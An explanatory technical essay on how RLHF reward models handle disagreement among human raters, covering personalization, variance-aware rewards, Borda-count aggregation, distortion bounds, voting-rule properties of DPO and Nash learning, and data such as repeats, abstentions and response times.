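Few people give enough feedback to train a reward model from scratch. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the reward into a part that everyone shares and a small part for each user.

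The shared part turns each answer into a short list of features, and the personal part is a list of weights. Suppose answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while B scores 1 and 2. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 3.5 and B a reward of 2. A user with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives A 1.6 and B 2.2, so this user prefers B. (In practice the model learns the features, and they may not have such clear meanings.)

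Training first fits the features and weights together on everyone's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights. If users have too little data even for that, Park and colleagues group them and learn one reward model per group. A larger group provides more data, but its model fits each member less closely. The paper proves bounds on how much data these methods need.

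Chidambaram and colleagues infer the groups with a method called expectation-maximization. It starts with a separate model for each group and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each rater belongs to each group, using all of that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each group's model on everyone's choices, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose raters in group 1 pick the long answer 90% of the time, raters in group 2 pick it 20% of the time, and the groups are equally large. A rater who picks the long answer once has an 82% chance of being in group 1, and a rater who picks it three times in a row has a 99% chance.

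They tested this on 1,500 simulated users, each answering 32 opinion questions with answers drawn from polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Average accuracy across the four countries was 73.5% with inferred groups and 73.0% with one model for everyone. Even grouping users by their true country reached only 74.0%, so there was little to gain. The method also requires a separate language model, or at least some separate parameters, for each group. It can settle on poor groupings if it starts from a bad initial guess, and it assumes distinct types when tastes probably vary continuously.

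General-purpose models have more room for improvement. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best one tested predicted individual preferences with less than 76% accuracy in every subject area. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained small reward models on human ratings of personalized answers, but the models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, which suggests the person an answer is for would be a better judge of it.

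If a developer later combines personal rewards into one system, people also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Park and colleagues compare this to users who leave extreme ratings to pull an online average toward their view. Their payment rule makes honest reporting the best strategy, but it requires raters to report probabilities over answers and bear a cost that depends on those reports.

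### Rewards with a variance

Another remedy is to give each answer an average reward and a variance, as in Thurstone's model with unequal fluctuations. The reward model can then represent disagreement even when the raters' identities are unknown.

In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the difference between two rewards follows a normal distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Suppose response A's average reward is 1 point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84% of raters prefer A, 16% call it a tie and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 60% prefer A, 17% call it a tie and 23% prefer B. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match all the annotators' labels.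 A pair counts as divided if the variances of its two rewards are large compared with the gap between their averages.

The table shows how well the models predicted annotators' choices and how well they detected divided pairs, using the measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The last row gives the results for a model that predicts the full distribution of ratings from 1 to 5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
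|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Average and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The variance improves detection without reducing accuracy, but the model still misses many divided pairs.

Choices between two answers don't by themselves determine the size of the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels for each answer, which show whether it is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. The fixed cutoffs for ties and slight preferences also avoid this problem.

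Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Its average is 1, because half the distribution lies above 1. The 84% chance puts 0 one standard deviation below the average, so the standard deviation is 1. If the chance of passing the first threshold were 69%, the standard deviation would be 2.

Fang and colleagues report improvements in both reward models and trained language models on four datasets with diverging preferences. However, they made the extra labels by applying the thresholds to scores from other reward models or AI judges. Each extra label therefore reflects one AI opinion of an answer rather than a range of human opinions, and the pairs are the only source of human disagreement.

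A learned variance is easy to add, and developers can use it to decide where to collect more labels. But they can't tell from it who disagrees or why. Careless raters can produce a large variance as easily as two groups with firm, opposite tastes.

### When not to personalize

If raters disagree because some of them missed an error, personalizing would give those people wrong answers more often. Ghafouri and colleagues report a case in PRISM that is even less suited to personalization, in which one person gave ratings of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. The question has a correct answer, and the ratings don't show a stable preference to adapt to.

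People can also prefer something that doesn't help them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) tested plans for solving math and trivia questions and found that users' preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped them, whether help was measured by accuracy or speed. A personalized reward trained on those preferences could learn each user's taste perfectly and still recommend less helpful plans.

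On some questions, a developer may want one policy for everyone. Shirali and colleagues give truth and safety as examples of areas where a broadly accepted standard may matter more than individual preferences. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Annotators disagreed about whether the answer should list some or reject the idea, but a user's preference for a list isn't a good reason to give one.

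Other disagreements have simpler solutions. About a fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified came from unclear requests, and in those cases a system can ask what the user meant. Length and format are better candidates for personalization, since the stakes are usually low and the differences are common. Even for these, a setting that users choose themselves may work better than a guess based on a few comparisons.

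How well such a guess works depends on why choices vary. Suppose a developer collects five comparisons from each user on similar pairs, then always gives the user the kind of answer they picked more often. In World 4, which has two firm groups, everyone gets the kind they prefer. In World 1, about 16% of users pick B by mistake at least three times out of five, so they get the kind they like less.

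## What one score learns from mixed preferences

Most developers train one reward model for everyone, so each answer gets a single score even when raters disagree about it. Bradley-Terry training combines the raters' preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count, which depends on how often an answer wins and not on how much people gain from it.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning*, by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, treats nearly every source of variation as hidden context, meaning an influence on the rater that is missing from the reward model's input. If z is the hidden context and u(A,z) is the value of answer A in that context, the rater picks the answer with the higher value and tosses a coin if the values are equal. The probability p(A,B) that the rater picks A over B is then the share of contexts in which A has the higher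 value, plus half the share in which they tie.

All four worlds from the cooked rice example fit this description. The hidden context is a passing error in World 1, whether the rater cares in World 2, which concern the rater has in mind in World 3, and the rater's identity in World 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Answers that mention the grant then lose most comparisons, and training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves most students a little reading, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

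### Why the fit follows the Borda count

An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count if the developer compares all pairs equally often, has unlimited data and lets each answer have its own score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

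The training loss is smallest when the model predicts the right number of wins for every answer. For each answer A, this means

average over B of σ(r(A) − r(B)) = average over B of p(A,B).

The right-hand side is A's Borda count. (A comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win, so that both averages run over the same answers.) The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

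Suppose a user asks for a line to open a wedding speech. Answer A is a risky joke, B is a gentle joke and C is a plain toast. The values in the table come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, risky joke | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| B, gentle joke | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
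| C, plain toast | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A, the risky joke, beats each of the others 60% of the time and has more than twice B's average value. But B, the gentle joke, has the highest Borda count because it beats C 90% of the time. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimized system gives B about four times as often as A.

An answer's Borda count is also the average of its percentile in each rater's ranking. The 60% of raters who love the risky joke rank it first of three, so they add the same amount to its count whether they value it at 4 or at 1,000.

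The result depends on which answers the developer includes. Adding two paraphrases of the risky joke, which raters like as much as the original, gives each of the three risky versions a Borda count of 0.55 and lowers the gentle joke to 0.525. The risky joke now comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural weakness of reward modeling. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers in the set, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

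### When the ranking matches average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fit does rank answers by average value. They treat each value as the answer's average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. The condition holds if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across answers, and if an answer with even a slightly higher average than another wins more than half of their comparisons. Normal and uniform deviations both qualify. The condition is similar to the Bradley-Terry model's assumption about error, but the deviations don't have to follow a Gumbel distribution. The wedding lines don't meet it because people's opinions of the risky joke vary much more than their opinions of the toast.

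Without such a condition, anonymous choices can't always reveal the ranking by average value, as Shirali and colleagues show. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters who never make mistakes. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Raters in both populations choose B over A half the time.

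Numerical ratings would solve this problem in principle, since a least-squares fit to people's values recovers the averages. But raters would all have to use the scale the same way.

### Careful raters hide how much they care

The raters in these examples always pick the answer they value more. If they sometimes make mistakes, their choices can show how strongly they feel. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9 to 70% of raters, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 to the other 30%. B has the higher average value, 0.93 against 0.70. Each rater picks A with probability σ(k × difference in value), where k measures how sharply the rater tells the answers apart. Overall,

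p(A,B) = 0.7 σ(0.1k) + 0.3 σ(−k).

| Sharpness k | The 70% choose A | The 30% choose A | All raters choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 45% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | almost never | 62% |
| No mistakes | 100% | never | 70% |

At a sharpness of 5, the majority often picks B by mistake because the two answers are close in value for them. The minority almost never makes a mistake because the difference is large for them. B therefore wins most comparisons, in line with its higher average. At a sharpness of 20, the majority also chooses consistently, so A wins. The winner changes at a sharpness of about 9.2.

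Optimization makes the difference larger. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, training on the less careful raters' choices produces a system that gives B 92% of the time, for an average value of 0.91. Training on the more careful raters' choices produces one that gives A 99% of the time, for an average value of 0.70.

This is no reason for developers to look for careless raters, because only mistakes that become rarer as the stakes rise carry information about strength of preference. Mistakes that affect every pair equally would move A's share towards 50% but never below it. Distinguishing 44% from an even split would take about 250 judgements. The averages also depend on a value of 1 meaning as much for one person as for another, which choices between two answers can't establish.

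### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value a training method can lose because it sees only comparisons. They assume values between 0 and 1 and logistic mistakes with sharpness k, as in the last example. A method's distortion is

(highest average value that any one system could achieve) / (average value that the trained system achieves),

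for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method never loses anything.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(k) = (k/4) / (σ(k) − 1/2).

The top of the fraction is the slope of the choice curve for tiny differences in value, and the bottom is its average slope up to the largest possible difference. At a sharpness of 20, a difference of 0.01 moves a rater's choice probability by about 0.05. A difference of 1 is a hundred times as large but moves the probability by 0.5, only about ten times as far. D(20) is therefore 10, which means that weak preferences get up to ten times as much weight as they should.

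The proof uses a population in which this weighting hides the best answer. With k = 20, suppose 9% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 91% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Raters then split almost exactly 50 to 50 on every pair. The special answer's average value is about ten times that of any other, but it can't be identified from the data.

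| Sharpness k | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 100 |

The Borda count has an upper limit of D(k) squared, as does RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting system. For large k, the worst case for the Borda count is at least about k, which is twice the minimum. Nash learning, which trains towards an equilibrium between two systems, achieves the minimum.

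RLHF can do far worse when developers limit how far training may move the system. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with k. Suppose k = 10, and nearly all comparisons are between a popular answer C and either A or B. All but one in 5,000 raters value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. The remaining raters value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B both lose almost every time, but B wins 245 comparisons in a million against C and A wins 223, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting system almost never produces C and the limit keeps it that way, the trained system can produce little besides A and B. Training then favors B, whose average value is about 1/500 of A's.

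This example requires raters to compare answers that are very different from those the starting system tends to give. In the standard pipeline, the starting system writes the answers that raters compare, and Gölz and colleagues have not determined how bad RLHF can be in that case.

Ordinary losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In the 70 to 30 example with k = 20, always giving A loses a factor of 0.93/0.70, or 1.33, compared with the guarantee's upper limit of 10. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-off group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, which fell to 1.08 when the system could serve groups differently.

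### A split vote after optimization

The penalty β determines how much of a disagreement remains after training. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) gives 0.1 as the default for direct preference optimization (DPO). The table repeats the earlier calculation for a 70 to 30 split with more values of β, again for a system that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

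| β | Odds of A against B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% |

Even a 55 to 45 split becomes 88 to 12 when β is 0.1.

Giving A almost every time still suits Worlds 1 and 2, where a system with β = 1 would only reproduce the raters' mistakes and random choices. In World 3, a system can do better only if it has a clue to the user's concern, such as a prompt that mentions food for a baby. In World 4, giving everyone A is right only if the system can't tell users apart and the designer accepts majority rule.

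Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, think the designer shouldn't accept it. They would have the system give one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% if three voters prefer the first and two prefer the second, so as not to ignore the minority. But a system that matches the split gives users the answer they prefer less often overall. In World 4, a system that gives A 70% of the time matches a user's preference on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of occasions, compared with 70% if it always gives A. The minority, however, gets its preferred answer 30% of the time instead of never.

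### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 upwards, the value was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average value still equaled the number. The Borda count, however, is 0.89 for option 0.79 but only 0.55 for option 1. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average.

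Their main experiment used a dataset from Anthropic that combines two kinds of comparison. In one half, raters picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they picked the less harmful one. The reward model doesn't receive the objective as input, but in the original data the objective could often be inferred from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. Because of this change, the experiment shows what effects hidden context can have but doesn't measure how much it mattered in the original dataset.

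They then scored 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
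| Average and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten value levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten value levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows use distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible values instead of one score. One version learns an average and a variance, and the other learns a probability for each of ten fixed levels. The cautious rows rank each answer by the value it should exceed in 99% of contexts. If a harmful answer has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, that value is about −2.7. For a safe answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about −0.2, so the safe answer ranks higher.

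Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, and the harmful answer outscored the other one slightly more often than it did with the ordinary model. The improvement came from ranking answers cautiously. Even the best cautious version did worse on jailbreaks than a model trained only on harmlessness, though that model was useless for judging helpfulness. If developers know which objective each rater used, they can train two models and choose how to combine them. The researchers only scored existing answers, so they didn't test whether a chatbot trained this way would resist jailbreaks.

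The distributions also helped to detect the mixture. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in value came from differences between answers and how much came from hidden context. For the version with an average and a variance, the share from differences between answers was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on both together. Zhang and colleagues later used averages and variances in a similar way to find pairs of answers that raters disagree about.

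### A reason to misreport

If the hidden context is the rater's identity, reward modeling works like an election, in which voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best. With β = 0.1, the optimized system would choose red about 21 times as often as blue.

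Now suppose two of the people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red. Red drops to five votes, and blue wins with six.

To misreport their preferences strategically, raters need a rough idea of how others will choose and a stake in the outcome. Paid annotators who judge random pairs probably have neither, but an organized group of users who give feedback to a public chatbot might have both. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed defense called the Median-of-MLEs, which leaves raters with little to gain from misreporting. It takes the median of several fitted models, which a few extreme raters can't move far.

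### The case for the Borda count and current practice

One advantage of the Borda count is that it favors answers most people find acceptable. The risky wedding joke has the highest average value, but 40% of raters get nothing from it, while everyone gets at least 1 from the gentle joke. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Critics usually object that such a rule rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as smoothing over sharp disagreement, so a chatbot might become bland partly because of its training loss, even if no rater likes bland answers best.

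Average value isn't clearly a better goal. It would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but it would also give the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Xiao and colleagues defend current practice on different grounds. They argue that RLHF works so well, even though the Borda count can reject an answer that beats every other by majority vote, because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Every recorded choice probability is then 0 or 1, and they prove that an answer that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score.

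However, an answer that wins every recorded comparison may not be the majority's choice. If a different random rater judges each pair of wedding lines, the risky joke and the gentle joke each win both of their comparisons 36% of the time. A neural network also learns from many similar prompts at once, which should restore the average proportions and therefore the Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues call the property "largely incidental", a result of keeping costs down. RLHF may succeed for the simpler reason that raters largely agree on many tasks, in which case most voting rules pick the same answer.

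When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend recording only the majority's choice. Training then ranks answers by how many majority votes they win (the Copeland rule), which puts the risky joke first. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems already use majority labels. But a 51 to 49 split then leaves the same record as a unanimous vote. For a prompt with only two answers, the labels no longer keep the score gap for a 70 to 30 split at 0.85, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

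The Borda theorem also assumes that each answer has its own score, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Borda count never ranks B above A if everyone prefers A, but that a reward model that only adds up weighted features can't reproduce the Borda count. Bradley-Terry training can make such a model score B above A even when every rater prefers A, because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons too. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how common it is in large neural networks.

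Another difference is that a new voter who ranks an answer first can hurt that answer under DPO, but never under the Borda count. Holliday and colleagues found an example in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 people ranked four answers to each prompt. With β = 0.1, adding one voter who ranked an answer first lowered its probability from 87% to 27%, because the voter's ranking of the other three answers raised a rival's score more than the first-place answer's. The starting system in this example strongly favored one of the other answers. When all four answers started out equally likely, the researchers found only negligible effects of this kind.

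DPO does pass another test that Nash learning can fail, which is that an answer's probability must never fall when an existing voter ranks it higher. For voters who rank all the answers, Nash learning passes only if its penalty is at least 0.125, and the experiments reported in "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", which introduced the method, used 0.008.

Developers can choose a voting rule explicitly instead of accepting one of these by default. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that follow other voting rules. But no loss that uses only pairwise choices can avoid the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues.

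## What data would tell the sources apart

To find out why choices vary, a developer has to collect more than anonymous choices, because a new training loss can't recover information that the records lack. The cheapest additions are asking the same rater twice and letting raters decline to choose.

### Three quantities behind one split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, by Manoj Saravanan, Rohit Kumar Salla and Shrikar Reddy Kota, works out what each addition reveals. In their model, a rater who looks at a pair prefers A, prefers B or has no preference, which covers ties, refusals, indecision and incomparability. In a forced choice, a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin. A rater's lean, m, is the probability that they prefer A minus the probability that they prefer B. Three quantities then describe the pair:

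- the average direction μ, which is the average of m over raters
- the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of m across raters
- the share of non-preferences α, which is the average probability of having no preference

Raters in a forced choice pick A with probability (1 + μ)/2, so a split of 70 to 30 gives μ = 0.4. The other two quantities don't appear in the formula. They are limited only by the fact that a rater can't lean further than they have preferences, so m is never larger in size than the probability of having one. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible:

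α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For the cooked rice example, α can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. The four worlds are extreme cases. Worlds 1 and 3 have α = 0 and τ = 0, World 2 has α = 0.6 and τ = 0.24, and World 4 has α = 0 and τ = 0.84.

Collecting additional anonymous choices doesn't help tell the sources apart. If two populations have the same μ, any method that uses such choices to distinguish them will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

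It is generous to assume that indifferent raters choose as if flipping a fair coin. Suppose A is the longer answer and the 60 indifferent raters in World 2 pick the longer answer 80% of the time. A then gets 88% of the choices instead of 70%, and we can no longer recover even μ from the data.

### Asking again, and allowing "no preference"

If a rater picks A a share q of the time and answers twice independently, the two answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Two different raters, drawn at random, differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of q. Subtracting the average disagreement within raters from the disagreement between raters gives

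2p(1 − p) − average of 2q(1 − q) = 2 × (average of q² − p²) = 2 × variance of q.

Since m = 2q − 1, the variance of m is four times the variance of q. Disagreement between raters therefore exceeds disagreement within raters by τ/2, half the persistent part.

| World | Two different raters disagree | One rater disagrees with themselves | Difference (τ/2) | Raters abstain, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
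| 1. Mild preference with errors | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Firm preference and indifference | 42% | 30% | 0.12 | 60% |
| 3. Accuracy or brevity in mind | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0% |
| 4. Two groups | 42% | 0% | 0.42 | 0% |

Asking raters the same question again identifies World 4, but it can't show that anyone in World 2 is indifferent. The same 30% switch rate would appear if half the raters picked A 94.5% of the time and the other half picked it 45.5% of the time. An option to abstain settles this, because in World 2, 40 raters would pick A, nobody would pick B and 60 would abstain. But this option alone can't separate World 1 from World 4, because raters in both would still split 70 to 30.

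Repeating the question and letting raters abstain each time can distinguish more populations than either method alone. In another population with the same μ and α as World 2, everyone has no preference 60% of the time and prefers A otherwise. Raters who abstain the first time always abstain again in World 2, but only 60% do in the other population. A single abstain button doesn't distinguish raters who find the answers equal from raters who can't compare them. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons measure the share of each group, provided raters use them as intended. Their model also assumes that adding a button changes nothing else. In practice, a rater with a mild preference might press it to save effort, which would make World 1 look like World 2.

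The rule about repeats assumes that a rater's two answers are independent. If half the raters in World 1 remembered their first answer and repeated it, self-disagreement would fall from 42% to 21%, and τ would appear to be 0.42 when it is zero. Repeats should therefore come days or weeks apart, mixed in with other pairs and with the two responses in a new order. Even a correctly measured τ may not reflect taste, since raters can differ just as persistently in skill or in how they read the instructions.

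Saravanan and colleagues turn their quantities into a rule for what a developer should do. If α is above a threshold, the developer should ask for richer feedback or abstain. Otherwise, the developer should personalize if τ is above its threshold and treat the variation as noise if it isn't. They tested the rule on 360 simulated pairs of three types, one for each action, with both thresholds at 0.15. Each pair had 512 anonymous choices, up to 64 repeats and up to 64 judgements with the option to abstain. Only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably led to the correct action for all three types. But the raters in all their tests were simulated to match the theory, so the tests check the algebra and the amount of data but not whether people behave this way.

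### Error or a change of concern?

Worlds 1 and 3 have identical rows in the table. A developer following the rule with thresholds of 0.15 would treat both as noise, although in World 3 every choice correctly reflects what the rater had in mind. To separate them, the developer needs to record the context, hold it fixed, or vary it.

The subtraction used for raters also works for contexts within one rater. Suppose each rater judges the rice answers twice with the same concern in mind. In World 3 they never contradict themselves, compared with 42% of the time when the concern can change. In World 1 they contradict themselves 42% of the time in both cases.

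A developer can try to hold the concern constant by describing the user's situation, such as standing at an open fridge. Everyone in World 3 would then pick the short answer each time. But the description may also make a close decision easy, and raters make fewer mistakes on easy decisions, so a fall in self-disagreement is suggestive but not conclusive.

Varying the situation is a more direct test of whether context matters. Half the raters could read that the user is at the fridge, and the other half that the user is storing food for a baby. If choices shift from B to A in the second group, context affects them. But this doesn't prove that raters in the original dataset had different situations in mind.

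Only a record of the context in ordinary use can show that. In World 3 the recorded concern would predict every choice, while in World 1 about 70% of raters would pick A whatever their concern. Raters may not know what influenced them, and most people in Wu's experiment explained choices they hadn't made. Asking raters about their concern before they see the answers would avoid after-the-fact explanations, but it might suggest a concern to them. Software can log the session, the previous task and the order of the answers without asking anyone.

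Studies should also repeat some choices within a session, as Birnbaum's true-and-error experiments do. If people reverse their choices less often within sessions than between them, that would point to a change in what they care about rather than to error.

### What response times add

Response times help show how strong a preference is, even when nobody answers twice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model to recover an average preference from anonymous choices.

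In this model, a rater gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. The running total starts at zero and moves with random jitter, drifting at an average rate v. The rater picks A when the total reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. The drift v is the difference in value between the answers to that rater, and b measures the rater's caution. If we ignore the time taken, the probability of picking A is

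p = σ(2bv),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2bv. The average final total is b(2p − 1). It must also equal the drift multiplied by the average time, so

average time = b(2p − 1) / v.

With b = 0.5, the score gap equals v. Choosing between two equally good answers then takes 0.25 units of time on average, compared with 0.19 for a gap of 2 and 0.05 for a gap of 10.

Response times distinguish the two populations below, which both choose A 70% of the time. An earlier example used the same populations to show that anonymous choices can't reveal the average gap.

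| Population | Average gap, A over B | Average time when picking A | Average time when picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a gap of 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% have a gap of 1.95, and 20% have a gap of −10 | −0.44 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A rater with a fixed drift takes the same time on average whichever answer they pick. In the second population, choices of B are faster on average because most of the people who pick B strongly prefer it.

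Echenique and colleagues convert each choice into an estimate of v. They multiply +1 for A or −1 for B by a weight that depends on the response time t. For fast choices, the weight is approximately

b/t − 1/b.

With b = 0.5, a choice made at time 0.05 counts for 8, one made at 0.1 counts for 3, and one made at 0.2 counts for about 0.65 (using the exact formula). Single estimates are very noisy, but with the exact weight they average to v for every v. The average over a mixed population is therefore its average drift, even if each rater contributes only one choice. Averaging choice probabilities doesn't recover the average drift, because the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences.

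The method also has to estimate b. It does so from the fastest answers, since the total rarely reaches a distant threshold quickly. For a large number λ,

b ≈ −ln(average of exp(−λt)) / √(2λ).

When λ is large, slow answers add almost nothing to the average. Echenique and colleagues reduce the error by combining the results for λ and 4λ, but the estimate of b still converges slowly.

In principle, this removes the loss of average value that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable with choices alone. But it doesn't reveal why choices vary. If the raters in World 3 feel as strongly on each occasion as the two groups in World 4, both worlds produce the same choices and times.

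### Tests, and one threshold for everyone

Echenique and colleagues first tested the estimator on simulated choices from mixed populations. Its error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit leveled off.

They then estimated how much people on average care about amount and delay, using 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They fitted each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and tried to recover the direction of this average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the new method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), an error of about 4 degrees. Bradley-Terry leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994, an error of about 6 or 7 degrees. The improvement is small, and the target itself came from Bradley-Terry fits to each person's choices.

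The estimator assumes everyone has the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which adds response times to a method for adapting to new users, also uses one fixed threshold for everyone. If thresholds differ, a cautious rater's slow answers look like weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate of b then approaches the lowest threshold in the population. Suppose some raters have a threshold of 0.5 and others have a threshold of 1, all with a drift of 1. The method uses 0.5 for everyone, so it estimates the cautious raters' preference at only about 12% of its true strength.

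If the thresholds are close together, the error is small. Developers can also estimate one threshold for each known group, such as raters who use the same interface. But they can't learn each person's threshold from one choice per anonymous rater.

### Timing people who read long answers

The time a rater spends on a pair of answers also includes reading. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. A 10% difference in reading speed would change this time by 42 seconds, which could easily hide differences in how long people take to decide.

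Echenique and colleagues can correct for reading time if it is the same for every choice. They leave varying reading times for future work, and suggest including the difficulty of long answers as a feature in the preference model. Reading time does vary, because answers differ in length and raters don't always read all of them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* tracked 300 raters' reading by blurring the text until they moved the mouse over it. These raters went back to an earlier section in 54% of trials and often skipped the later parts of answers. A quick choice could therefore mean that the rater had a strong preference or skipped part of an answer. Still, raters agreed less when reading times were longer, so the times contain some information about how hard a decision was.

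*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that information improves a reward model. The method ranks comparisons by response speed and trains the model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones, without assuming a particular formula for response times. In simulations, it matched Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83% of the data.

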